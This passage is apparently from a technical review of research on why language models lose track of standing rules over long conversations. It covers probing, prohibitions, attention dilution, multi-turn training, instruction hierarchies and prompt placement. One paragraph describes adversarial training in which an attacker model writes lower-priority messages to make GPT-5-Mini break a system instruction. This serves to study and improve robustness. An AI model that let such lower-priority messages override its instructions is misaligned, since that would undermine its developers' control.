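Instead of asking a model to recite a rule, researchers can examine the vectors it computes while it answers. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind, which tested facts rather than rules. The researchers gave small open models 100 pairs of random codes and asked for the code paired with a particular key. For each layer, they trained a simple classifier to predict the position of the right pair from the last token's vector. In the best layer, the classifier was almost always right, even when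 the model's answer was wrong.

They called this "know but don't tell". But the classifier found only where the pair was, and they acknowledge that a model may have this information and still not use it in its answer. The question also named the key, which gave the model a cue for locating the pair that it wouldn't have for an old formatting rule.

In *PRISM*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) recovered instructions instead of facts. They trained a modified copy of Qwen3.5-9B to list the instructions behind a reply, using only the vectors from the reply's last 128 tokens. The copy recovered 76.7% of the instructions on average. Nobody asked the original model to recall anything, so a question couldn't have drawn its attention back to the instructions.

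When the researchers recomputed those vectors without letting the reply attend to the prompt, the copy still recovered 53.8%. A reply therefore carries traces of the instructions it was written under, and later replies could use these traces. But for prompts that constrained role, style, format or topic, recovery fell from 76.1% to 48.1%, so much of the information about those constraints came from attending to the prompt itself.

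The copy also recovered many harmful requests that the model had refused, which shows that a model can encode an instruction without carrying it out. But this is an easy case, because a model has to recognize a harmful request to refuse it. A better test would use replies late in a chat that break a formatting rule. The main test prompts were only about 1,000 tokens long, much shorter than many chats.

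### Prohibitions and requirements

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that models stop following rules about what they must not do sooner than rules about what they must do. In each of 4,416 trials across 12 models, a model investigated a fault in a web application. At turn 2, the user told it to read a policy file with eight formatting rules and acknowledge them. At a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules.

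The clearest decline was in Mistral Large 3. The table shows how often its reports followed each rule, with 30 trials per turn.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
| No Markdown headers | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No use of "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
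| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a fixed tag | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

Compliance stayed high for the requirements and for two of the five prohibitions. The three prohibitions where it declined all ban Markdown formatting, which is common in detailed technical reports. The division between prohibitions and requirements is therefore too broad even for this model.

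It fits the other models less well. Gamage reports results for individual rules from four of them. Qwen 3.5's adherence to the bullet rule fell from 60% to 10%, but the model also added the closing tag in fewer than half of its reports at every turn. Nemotron 120B included the incident number 37% of the time at turn 5 and 100% of the time at turn 25. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, so a strict architectural limit can't apply to its design at these lengths.

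Gamage suggests that Gemma may have succeeded because of its training or architecture, or because the provider kept reinserting the system prompt. The last explanation is unlikely because reinserting the system prompt wouldn't repeat the rules. Gamage describes them as system-prompt instructions, but the published system prompt doesn't contain them. They came from a file, so the experiment also can't show how well models follow the same rules in a system prompt, which usually has more authority.

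Other tests don't find that models are generally worse at following prohibitions. In DriftBench, models broke or stretched prohibitions in 2.5% of checks, the lowest rate for any type of hard constraint, compared with 19.8% for limits on resources. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on coding tasks over several turns. The models broke 23.8% of the rules that required an action or set a minimum, and 20.8% of those that banned something or set a maximum.

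Gamage's prohibitions also give the model more chances to fail than the requirements do. The model can meet the requirement to include the incident number by mentioning it once, but it can break the ban on bullet points anywhere in the report. Gamage labels both rules "hard" and concludes that difficulty can't explain the gap. But Gamage assigned those labels in advance instead of measuring difficulty, and adding a fixed number to a long report is probably easier than writing the whole report without a bullet point.

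### Whether attention dilution explains the decline

Gamage attributes the decline to attention dilution but had no access to the models' attention weights, so the evidence comes from experiments that added text to the context. One version added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. Another added slightly longer descriptions, with the same structure, of 20 monitoring tools unrelated to cloud operations or security.

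Gamage ran the second version only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The cloud-tool descriptions raised the share of trials with a broken rule by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini and 7.3 in Llama. Gamage estimates that the number of added tokens accounts for 38% of that effect in Gemini and none of it in Llama. The monitoring descriptions were longer but did less harm, which suggests that adding tokens is not enough to weaken the rules. Dilution could still explain the result if descriptions related to the task received higher attention scores and so took more attention from the rules.

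Neither of these models was among those with the clearest decline, and Mistral's results are hard to reconcile with an effect of token count. From turn 10 onward, Mistral followed the bullet rule at least as often with the cloud-tool descriptions as without them, and at turn 25 the rate was 20% in both versions. This could depend on where the provider places the descriptions. If they come before the conversation, as is common, they add competing tokens without moving the rules further from the report.

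Across all the models, trials with more tokens had more failures, while the number of turns made no clear difference once Gamage accounted for tokens. But much of the difference in tokens came from the cloud-tool descriptions, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its content.

Another possible explanation is that the model copies its earlier replies. A reply that begins with "STATUS:" gives it a visible example to copy, whereas a reply without bullet points shows only plain text or numbered lists. Gamage argues that copying would make adherence to requirements high from turn 5 onward, which wasn't the case in Nemotron. But if examples build up over a conversation, adherence should start lower and rise, as it did for Nemotron's incident number. Better evidence against copying is that Qwen never came to include its closing tag reliably.

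Huang, Choshen and colleagues found that models carry stylistic habits from earlier replies into later ones, so copying could also make the bullet rule fail more often. Gamage acknowledges that this may have inflated the failure rates and proposes replacing the earlier replies with perfect ones to see how much of the decline remains.

### Rules that oppose a model's habits

A rule against bullet points is hard to follow if the model would normally use them. To measure this effect, Huang, Que and colleagues ran their coding tasks without the rule and recorded what models did by default. They labeled other rules by hand. All 12 models scored lower on rules that opposed the default than on all rules together, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points.

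That comparison understates the difference, because the overall score includes the rules that oppose the default. Those rules make up about 52% of the scored cases, so an average gap of 5.8 points from the overall score means a gap of about 12 points from the remaining rules.

A judge model helped score 86.8% of the cases, and a different judge often disagreed with it. But every model also showed the gap on rules that a program could check alone, where it averaged 13.1 points from the overall score. The experiment doesn't show whether compliance with such rules also declines faster over a conversation.

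Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied the same conflict in a much simpler setting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to complete a sentence with one word, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. In a second version, the prompt banned that word. Rana calls the probability of the word without the ban its semantic pressure, P₀, and fitted this formula to 40,000 answers to the banned version:

probability of using the word = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

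The formula gives a failure rate of 5% when P₀ is 0 and 45% when P₀ is 1. In the data, the model used the banned word in 5% of answers when P₀ was below 0.2 and in 44% when P₀ was 0.8 or higher. Results varied widely between prompts, so P₀ predicts average failure rates much better than individual failures.

The ban received about the same share of the model's attention whether the model obeyed it or not. When the pressure was high, the banned word in the instruction received 1.1% of the attention in failures and 1.2% in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.6% in both. So a lower share of attention doesn't explain these failures, although similar attention weights don't show that the model used the instruction equally well.

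The difference appeared in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In the final layer, the feedforward part raised the banned word's score in both groups, by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention lowered the score by only 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. The feedforward part contains much of what the model learned in training, so this result suggests a strong learned tendency that the ban failed to overcome.

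Rana then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. Rana ran the model on the prompt with the ban, but replaced the current token's vector after one layer with the vector from the run without the ban. Doing this in the first 18 layers had almost no effect, because later layers could still get information about the ban from its own tokens. In runs where the model had obeyed the ban, the replacement raised the banned word's probability by 0.24 after the second-to-last layer and 0.38 after the last. The 0.38 follows from the method, because no layers remain after that point and the replacement restores the answer the model would have given without the ban. The more informative result is that the ban takes effect late at the position where the model chooses its word.

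In failures, the same replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, so the ban had made the word more likely on average. The patching test included extra low-pressure prompts, where this happens most. Naming the word raised its probability in 27% of all failures, compared with 13% of successes. A ban on bullet points may not have this effect, because it names a format and doesn't contain the symbols the model has to avoid.

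A ban is probably easier to follow when the model has other good ways to do the task. Rana's sentences had one natural answer, and the ban ruled it out. In the word game Taboo, a player can describe a word in many ways without the forbidden terms. *Don't Say It!* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-4b followed the game's rules 98.5% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b, which reasoned before answering, did so 92.3% of the time. Without the list of forbidden words, only 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions would have passed. A comparison of four suppliers could also work well as a table or paragraphs instead of bullet points, so Rana's high failure rates may not apply to it.

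### How a fading rule could look like a failing prohibition

A strong habit and attention dilution can also combine. As an invented example, suppose that a model with no rule against either uses bullet points in 95% of its reports and the word "however" in 10%. Suppose also that a rule lowers the log-odds of each by 5 early in a conversation but by only 3 later on. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

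| | No rule | Rule early in the conversation | Rule later in the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with bullet points | 95% | 11% | 49% |
| Reports with "however" | 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

In the example, both rules lose the same amount of influence, but only the bullet rule is visibly broken. Mistral's steady avoidance of "however" is therefore weak evidence that this rule kept its full influence. The loss in the example could come from dilution, greater distance or earlier replies that broke the rule.

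The same pattern could appear even if the rule had not weakened. By turn 25, the model has more findings to report than at turn 5, which may make it more likely to use lists. Every version of Gamage's experiment included the rules, so the results don't show how often Mistral would have used bullet points without them at either turn. If that rate rose over the conversation, the increase would explain some of the fall from 73% to 20%.

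## Whether training closes the gap between one turn and many

Models do much worse on a task that a user explains over several turns than on the same task given in a single message. Training has closed most of this gap in small models, so the gap isn't a strict architectural limit, at least in conversations of about five turns. Training models to keep following standing rules has had more mixed results, and one kind of training made models worse at finding information far back in the context.

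### The same task, whole or in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each one into small pieces. One math problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and gives the numbers later. Other tasks involved writing code, database queries and commands for software tools, describing tables and summarizing documents. Fifteen models tried the instructions ten times each in three conditions:

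- the original instruction in one message
- all the pieces in one message, as a bullet list
- one piece per turn, from a simulated user

When models received an instruction in pieces, one per turn, they lost an average of 39% of the score they got with the original instruction. When they received the same pieces as a list in a single turn, they kept 95.1% of that score. Splitting an instruction also rewords it, but the rewording explains a loss of only about 5%, so most of the rest must come from spreading the pieces over several turns. Small models were more sensitive to the rewording. OLMo-2-13B, for example, lost 13.5% with the list.

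The multi-turn condition even had an advantage on tasks with a right answer, because models could try again after each new piece and one correct attempt at any point counted as success.

In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the loss appeared as soon as the researchers split an instruction into two pieces, and splitting it further made little difference. A second turn adds little text, so attention dilution and distance are unlikely to be the main causes.

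Laban and Hayashi divide the drop in performance from one turn to many into a fall in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on repeated attempts at the same instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that performance drops mostly because models become less reliable, rather than less able.

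This conclusion partly depends on the definitions. In one of the paper's invented examples, a model solves nine of ten problems on every attempt when it gets the whole instruction at once. Over several turns, it solves each of those nine problems on only six or seven of ten attempts. Its aptitude stays at 90%, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 90 points, so a general fall in the chance of success can count entirely as lost reliability. In the actual measurements, the same weights still often succeed over several turns, which is evidence against a strict architectural limit at these lengths.

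### How early guesses do harm

Models often answer before they have all the information. For example, a model told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60 might answer "3 hours". If the user then adds that 8 snowballs melt every hour, Jay gains only 12 an hour, and the right answer becomes 5 hours. But the wrong answer is still in the context, and the model may build on it.

In the code and math tasks, models scored 30.9 on average when their first full answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when they answered late. This comparison doesn't prove that answering early lowers scores, because some instructions may both lead models to answer early and be harder to solve.

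Another of Laban and Hayashi's tests is better evidence. They added a final message that repeated all the pieces, so it contained the same information as the list. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it got the list without any earlier conversation. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.5%, compared with 84.4%. The earlier conversation must therefore have lowered the scores even after the user had restated everything.

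The models' answers also grew as the conversations went on. Even among correct programs, those from multi-turn conversations were 27% longer than those from single messages. This suggests that models tend to patch their old answers instead of starting again. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, lost about as much performance as the other models.

### The argument that training can't help

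Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that larger models or better training alone can't close this gap. They separate working out what the user wants from doing it:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The sum runs over everything the user might mean. If a model understands only 60% of problems and solves 95% of those, it will solve about 57% overall, apart from lucky guesses. Improving its problem-solving without improving its understanding can add at most three points.

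The argument then runs as follows:

1. Users leave out part of what they want, and different intentions can lead to the same words.
2. The missing details are therefore not in the conversation.
3. Without them, a model assumes what a typical user would want.
4. More scale or training gives the model a better picture of the typical user, but not of this one.

This is correct when the user has left something out. If nobody mentions that the snowballs melt, the model can't know it, however it was trained. But by the end of a test conversation, the simulated user has normally supplied every piece, and the list condition shows that the pieces are enough. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model usually has the facts but fails to work out how to apply them.

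They also cite a relative loss of about 60% in models of all sizes as evidence that scale doesn't help. This seems to be a misreading, because models in Laban and Hayashi's experiment kept roughly 60% of their scores. The share they kept did vary fairly little, from 50.5% to 66.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that it is similar across models because developers train them on similar data. If so, different training might change it.

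Their own remedy is a mediator, a second language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request. It follows guidelines that another model derives from a few earlier failures and successes. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's average score on four tasks from 48.5% to 72.6%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's from 60.8% to 81.9%. With the original instructions, the two models averaged about 91% and 95%. One guideline was to collect every detail the user had given and ignore the assistant's replies. That would help only if the details were already in the conversation, so the mediator's success counts against the second step of the argument.

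### A model as its own teacher

*Found in Conversation* tested whether training could close the gap. Chen and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on school math problems that a user gives in pieces. They left each model's original weights unchanged and trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights.

In the first stage, the models learned from example conversations to wait or ask for missing details until they had the whole problem. The final reply in each example was usually a correct answer that the same model had given to the bullet-list version of the problem.

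The second stage is self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own behavior under easier conditions:

1. The student, which is the model with its adapter, goes through a conversation and writes its own reply to each piece except the last.
2. The teacher, which is the original model without the adapter, gets the bullet list and writes a full answer.
3. Both process the teacher's answer token by token, the teacher after the list and the student after the conversation. At each position, each of them gives a probability for every possible next token.
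4. The training software measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the adapter to reduce it.

If p is the teacher's set of probabilities, q is the student's and m is the average of the two, the difference is

½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The result is 0 if p and q are identical and at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose the teacher gives "5" a probability of 90% and "3" a probability of 10%, while the student gives them 40% and 60%. The difference is 0.15. If training moves the student to 80% and 20%, it falls to 0.01.

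The table shows accuracy on 103 test problems, with ten attempts at each.

| Model | List, before training | Several turns, before training | Several turns, after training | List, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
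| Phi-4-14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% | 88.0% |

After training, the models' multi-turn accuracy was 92% to 100% of their original accuracy with the list. Training also lowered the smallest model's accuracy with the list by 7.6 points.

Self-distillation helped more when the student wrote its own earlier replies. The first stage alone raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 55.6%. Self-distillation then raised it to 60.0% when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection, and to 71.7% when the student wrote them. The second version is closer to real use, where the model has to continue from its own replies.

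A system prompt telling the models to wait was less reliable. It raised Phi-4's accuracy from 61.2% to 67.9% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 44.7% to 31.3%.

The skill partly carried over to other tasks. After brief further training on 96 to 201 database examples, Phi-4's multi-turn accuracy on database queries rose from 38.5% to 82.2%, close to its original 85.0% with the list. This training covered only final answers, so the models' habit of waiting for information came from the math training.

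### What closing the gap shows

These results refute the premise that the conversation lacks the information the model needs. The trained models got no user history or extra facts at test time, yet they solved most of the problems they had previously solved only from a list. Liu and colleagues' argument still holds when a user never supplies a necessary detail, though even then training can help by teaching the model to ask. Chen and colleagues compared each model only with itself, so their comparison doesn't test Liu and colleagues' claim about scale.

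The results also rule out a strict architectural limit on these tasks, since the adapters left each model's design essentially unchanged. But the results don't prove that earlier training caused the failure. Chen and colleagues suggest that standard post-training encourages early answers by rewarding the next reply, but they didn't test this by training a model without that reward.

It is also unclear whether the trained models got better at recovering from their own mistakes, because they guess less often and so have fewer wrong answers in the context. In a small test where the user gave false numbers and later corrected them, the trained Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.5% of the problems, compared with 71.0% when the user made no errors. So it could handle a user's corrections, but its own wrong answers may be harder to discard.

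The same training might not help a model keep a standing rule. A rule like "no bullet points" is complete from the start, so waiting or asking for more details wouldn't help.

A chat with a standing rule may be more like the translation task in which Laban and Hayashi found no clear loss. In that task, the user added two sentences per turn, and the models could translate them without revising their earlier translations. Requests in a chat are often just as self-contained. The average loss of 39% is therefore poor evidence of how often models break standing rules.

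### Training that damages long-range recall

Training can also create a failure that looks like it comes from the architecture. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied hybrid models, which combine a few standard attention layers with layers that keep a compressed summary of the text. They fine-tuned the same HypeNet models either on step-by-step solutions to math problems or on ordinary instructions. They then hid a piece of information in a long text and asked the models to retrieve it.

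| Fine-tuning | 9B model, 32,000 tokens | 9B model, 256,000 tokens | 5B model, 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 67.2% | 93.4% |
| Math reasoning | 89.0% | 9.4% | 83.6% |
| Ordinary instructions | 86.4% | 78.4% | 93.6% |

The design was the same in each column, so the drop to 9.4% must come from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on reasoning examples from another collection, which the researchers used to test coding, lowered the same score to 22.4%. But the effect depends on length. At 32,000 tokens, still longer than most sixteen-turn chats, math training improved the 9B model's recall. The 5B model also lost much less at 256,000 tokens.

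To locate the damage, Zhou and colleagues restored the query and key matrices in the standard attention layers to their values before fine-tuning and left the other weights as they were. On a harder version of the test at 256,000 tokens, this raised the 9B model's accuracy from 22.8% to 42.6%, compared with 52.0% before fine-tuning. Its math scores fell only slightly. Restoring the value matrices instead didn't help in the 2B model. Fine-tuning therefore did some of its damage in the matrices that determine where a head attends, so attention and training can both be part of the same explanation.

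Zhou and colleagues theorize that each step of a solution depends mainly on the step before it, so training on solutions gives little practice with distant text. They prove that under this assumption the training signal for an attention score shrinks exponentially with distance. But their measurements don't fit this theory well, because tokens in the reasoning text were related over longer distances than tokens in ordinary prose, with a typical scale of 172 tokens compared with 115. The two sets of training data may also have differed in other ways that affected recall.

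The experiment tests whether a model can find a fact when asked, so it can't show whether reasoning examples make models worse at following earlier instructions. It does show that a long-range failure in one model doesn't prove that its design is the cause. The models that learned from scratch to recall whole lists support the same point, since training gave them an ability that their design might have seemed to prevent.

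### Training on rules that change

Varshney and Yadav came closest to testing the training explanation for standing rules. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on conversations of four to eight turns in which users added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. Half the conversations also included an unrelated request before returning to the task.

The models first learned to list the current and withdrawn rules before each answer. They were then trained on their own output, using only turns where the list was exactly right and a program found no broken rules. This taught Llama to write a correct list in 92% of turns with familiar kinds of rules, but Llama also became much more likely to keep applying rules the user had withdrawn.

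Varshney and Yadav therefore added preference training, which uses pairs of replies to make the model more likely to write the better one. In most pairs, the worse reply applied a withdrawn rule. This stage used 931 pairs and took 17 minutes. The table shows Llama's results on 300 new conversations. Six of the 18 kinds of rules in these conversations had not appeared in training.

| Version of Llama | Current rules followed | Withdrawn rules still applied | Conversations without a mistake |
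|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 13.0% | 29.0% |
| After learning to list rules | 85.3% | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| After preference training as well | 83.4% | 9.4% | 37.0% |
| Average of the original and final weights | 88.5% | 15.2% | 41.3% |

The final model still made a mistake in 63% of conversations. Its accuracy also fell from 40.0% to 33.6% at the third turn of Multi-IF, a test that adds instructions over three turns without withdrawing any, and from 72.5% to 66.0% on the single prompts of IFEval. Many instructions in these tests were of kinds that the training didn't cover, so the model had learned to handle certain rules better without becoming better at following instructions in general. Averaging its weights with the original model's reversed most of these losses but also removed the improvement on withdrawn rules.

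Varshney and Yadav also trained a separate copy of Llama only on single prompts with rules. In the new conversations, it followed 84.7% of current rules, slightly more than the fully trained model's 83.4%, so practice with long conversations may not be the main thing models need. Multi-turn training had a clearer benefit for withdrawn rules, since a model can't learn from single prompts that a user may cancel a rule later. The single-prompt model still applied withdrawn rules 16.4% of the time.

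The share of Qwen's conversations without a mistake rose from 16.3% to 35.7%, a larger gain than this version of Llama made. When the researchers repeated Llama's training with a different random seed, its share also rose by about 19 points, from 25.0% to 44.3%. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and Varshney and Yadav note that stronger models might make fewer of these errors to begin with.

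### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to follow a system prompt when a user contradicts it. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces this work to the instruction hierarchy that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024. The original version ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as web search. OpenAI later added a rank for developer messages between system and user messages.

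Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy with sets of acceptable replies. Let Cᵢ be all the replies that satisfy the instructions at rank i, and let Bᵢ₋₁ be the replies that the higher ranks allow. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply satisfies both, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none does

Suppose the system prompt bans bullet points. If the user asks for bullet points, no reply can satisfy both instructions, so the model should ignore the user's request. But a request for a long comparison of four suppliers doesn't conflict with the ban, because the model can write the comparison in paragraphs. If it uses bullets anyway, it has broken the system prompt without any conflict between instructions. The hierarchy also doesn't help when the ban and the later request come from the same user, because both have the same rank.

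To train GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts, Guo and colleagues gave it simple high-priority instructions, such as including a certain word or writing valid JSON. A second model, acting as an attacker, wrote a lower-priority message to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, then tested and revised the message. A program scored GPT-5-Mini's replies, and reinforcement learning made replies that followed the original instruction more likely.

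After training, average performance on 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score on one test of conflicts between the system and the user rose from 84% to 95%, while the score for conflicts between the system and a developer stayed at 86%. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary conversations, winning 66% of comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model, down from 71%. These figures measure how well a model resists a competing instruction, not whether it still applies an unopposed one many turns later.

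The kinds of conflict in the training data matter too. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked cases where two instructions set different goals, rather than one restricting how the model carries out the other. Adding such cases improved how well Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B prioritized instructions in tasks they hadn't been trained on.

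Developers can also combine this kind of training with longer conversations. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on multi-turn conversations, including some in which the user challenges a system prompt that the model must follow throughout. The model is trained only on its reply to the last message, and the conversation before it is synthetic. This may be a weakness, because training in Chen and colleagues' math experiment worked better when the model continued from its own earlier replies.

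### From short conversations to long ones

The strongest results for training come from short conversations. Test conversations averaged a little over five turns in *Found in Conversation* and had at most eight in Varshney and Yadav's work. Canaverde and colleagues found that models followed even a single rule less often as conversations grew longer, so a model that follows instructions better at turn 8 after training might still get worse in later turns.

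The small transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on short strings did badly on much longer ones, because short strings had not required them to attend strongly enough to the first symbol. Similarly, a model trained only on eight-turn chats may learn to give a rule just enough influence for eight turns. But a chat model has processed many long texts in earlier training, so it may need fewer long chats than a model trained from scratch.

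Researchers could use self-distillation to test whether training closes the gap. The teacher would get "no bullet points" and the request for a supplier report in one message. The student would get the rule at turn 1 and the request at turn 16, after writing all the replies in between. Training would bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's throughout the report. They could also carry out the earlier thought experiment with two models of the same design by training copies of one model on chats of different lengths.

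The tests should use conversations much longer than those in training, for example 100 turns. They should also include rules that the user later withdraws, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by following every rule it was ever given.

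## How wording, placement and summarised histories affect adherence

According to the prompting explanation, a model that broke a rule would have followed it, with the same weights, if someone had worded the rule differently, put it elsewhere or repeated it. Experiments support this for some failures, though the better text often also adds information that the original left out. In long sessions, a model may also break a rule because software has removed it from the context.

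### What the explanation claims

Two prompts state the same rule if exactly the same replies satisfy both. "No bullet points in any reply" and "Write every reply without bullet points" state the same rule. "No bullet points, please" and "No bullet points in this chat, including in reports" don't, because the first leaves unclear whether the rule covers reports. The prompting explanation is true of a failure if replacing the prompt with another that states the same rule, while leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged, makes the model follow the rule clearly more often over many runs.

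If rewording an instruction without moving it makes the model follow it, the model can use text at that distance, which rules out a strict architectural limit at that length. If the model follows the instruction only when a copy is placed at the end of the context, it can follow the rule at close range but may still be unable to use the earlier copy.

Neither result rules out training as a cause. A model that follows only one of two equally clear wordings has learned the skill too narrowly, and developers could train it on more varied wordings. The prompt alone is at fault only if it was ambiguous or contradictory, since no amount of training would let a model know which meaning a particular user intended.

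### Rewriting a long list of instructions

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave three models single prompts with 1 to 20 instructions, drawn at random from a set of 22 that a program can check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote the longer lists. It grouped the instructions by type, merged those that overlapped, noted which to prioritize in a conflict, and added a final line telling the model to verify every item. The table shows the share of instructions each model followed when given 20.

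| Version of the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.7% | 45.3% | 20.4% |
| Rewritten | 56.0% | 50.3% | 32.2% |
| Original with padding | 48.6% | 48.2% | 21.2% |
| Original, sorted by type | 50.1% | 46.3% | 21.4% |

Over lists of 8 to 20 instructions, rewriting raised GPT-5-mini's average by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3, while Sonnet's fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. Padding and sorting did little for the two weaker models, so their gain must come from something else in the rewrite. But the same two changes lowered Sonnet's average by 13 to 14 points. Sonnet, the strongest model, was therefore sensitive to the prompt too, but the original version already suited it.

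The rewrite also changed more than the wording. Anand and Chattaraj didn't remove contradictory instructions, and 15 of the 231 possible pairs can't be satisfied together. About 82% of prompts with 20 of the 22 instructions include both a 50-word maximum and a 150-word minimum. Rewording can't resolve these conflicts, but a note about priorities can change which instruction the model breaks. In one example with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced valid JSON (a data format), which made four of the others impossible to follow. A note telling it to give up the JSON would raise its score, although this would mean choosing between the user's requirements. The padded and sorted versions don't test for this effect.

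Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model works out the structure of a messy list on its own, while a weaker one needs it written out. When they repeated the test with nine models from three companies, the smallest model from each company gained 6 to 9 points, while the largest changed by between −2 and +4. The correlation between a model's original score and its gain was −0.85, but this probably overstates the relationship, because an original score that is low by chance also inflates the gain.

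If their suggestion is right, rewriting supplies something larger models have already learned, so the need for it comes partly from a weakness in the model. Even with the rewrite, GPT-5-mini missed about two-thirds of the instructions in the longest lists. The study tested only single prompts, so it can't show whether better wording helps a model keep following a rule through a conversation.

### Moving and repeating a rule

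*The Compliance Gap* tested whether placement affects adherence to instructions about how to do a task. In a typical task, the model was told to check 50 files by opening each one individually, although it also had a tool that could process them all at once. Over 192 sessions, average adherence was 26% when the instruction was in a tool's description and 65% when the prompt repeated it.

A tool description normally explains what a tool does, so a model may not treat a sentence there as an instruction. The repeated version changes both the number of copies and their positions, which is a common confound.

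The paper reports that content has four times the effect of position because content accounts for 35.8% of the variation in adherence and position for 8.9%. These shares depend on the wordings and positions that the experiment included. The 35.8% also appears with the results of a separate experiment on wording, in which one of the four versions is described simply as "check these files". All six models scored 0% with that version. If that was the whole instruction, the models were never asked to open files individually, and part of the effect of content is the difference between having a rule and having none. A 39-point gap between two placements is large in any case.

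No wording worked best for every model. GPT-4o never complied when told "do NOT batch read", but its adherence was 62% when the request came from "a senior auditor". Claude Sonnet 4's adherence was 100% with the first wording and 31% with the second. In another test, a single correction partway through led to compliance in all 30 sessions that had started with the default wording. The models could clearly do the task, but the correction may have been the first explicit statement of the rule. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

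Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested much longer histories in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They put one of 15 rules, such as drafting emails without sending them, into the first user message of a history of about 100,000 tokens, then asked gpt-oss-120b a question with two possible answers, only one of which followed the rule. For the last two rows of the table, another copy of the same model first replaced the history with a short summary.

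| What the model received | Tool-using agent | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the rule | 46.1% | 49.1% | 51.2% |
| Full history with the rule in the first message | 65.1% | 70.7% | 59.2% |
| Summary of the history with the rule | 58.5% | 53.9% | 54.6% |
| Summary with the rule added at the end | 98.3% | 94.5% | 93.6% |

Even with the full history, the rule raised adherence by only 8 to 22 points. The model nearly always followed the same rule when it came right after a summary. Summarising the history also removed about 99% of the text, so the gain could come from less dilution, a shorter distance or fewer distractions. To isolate the effect of placement, the researchers would have to add the rule at the end of the full history.

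The effect was smaller still in two other models. With the tool-using agent's history, putting the rule in the first message raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's adherence from 44.5% to 45.7% and Gemma-4-E4B's from 37.9% to 39.3%. Qwen did better with the summaries, at 59.8%, although fewer than one in five of them contained the rule. A short context may therefore make the right answer more likely even without the rule. Wang and colleagues didn't test summaries of histories that had never contained the rule, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a shorter context from the effect of the rule.

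The chat histories are also unusual. Each one joins about 128 separate conversations on related topics, so a reader might wonder whether a rule from the first still applies in later ones. In the version used here, the rule began with "For the rest of this session", which makes clear how long it applies, but the history is still unnatural.

### Reminders during a conversation

Developers can also repeat a rule during a conversation, which matched split-softmax over part of the range that Li and colleagues tested.

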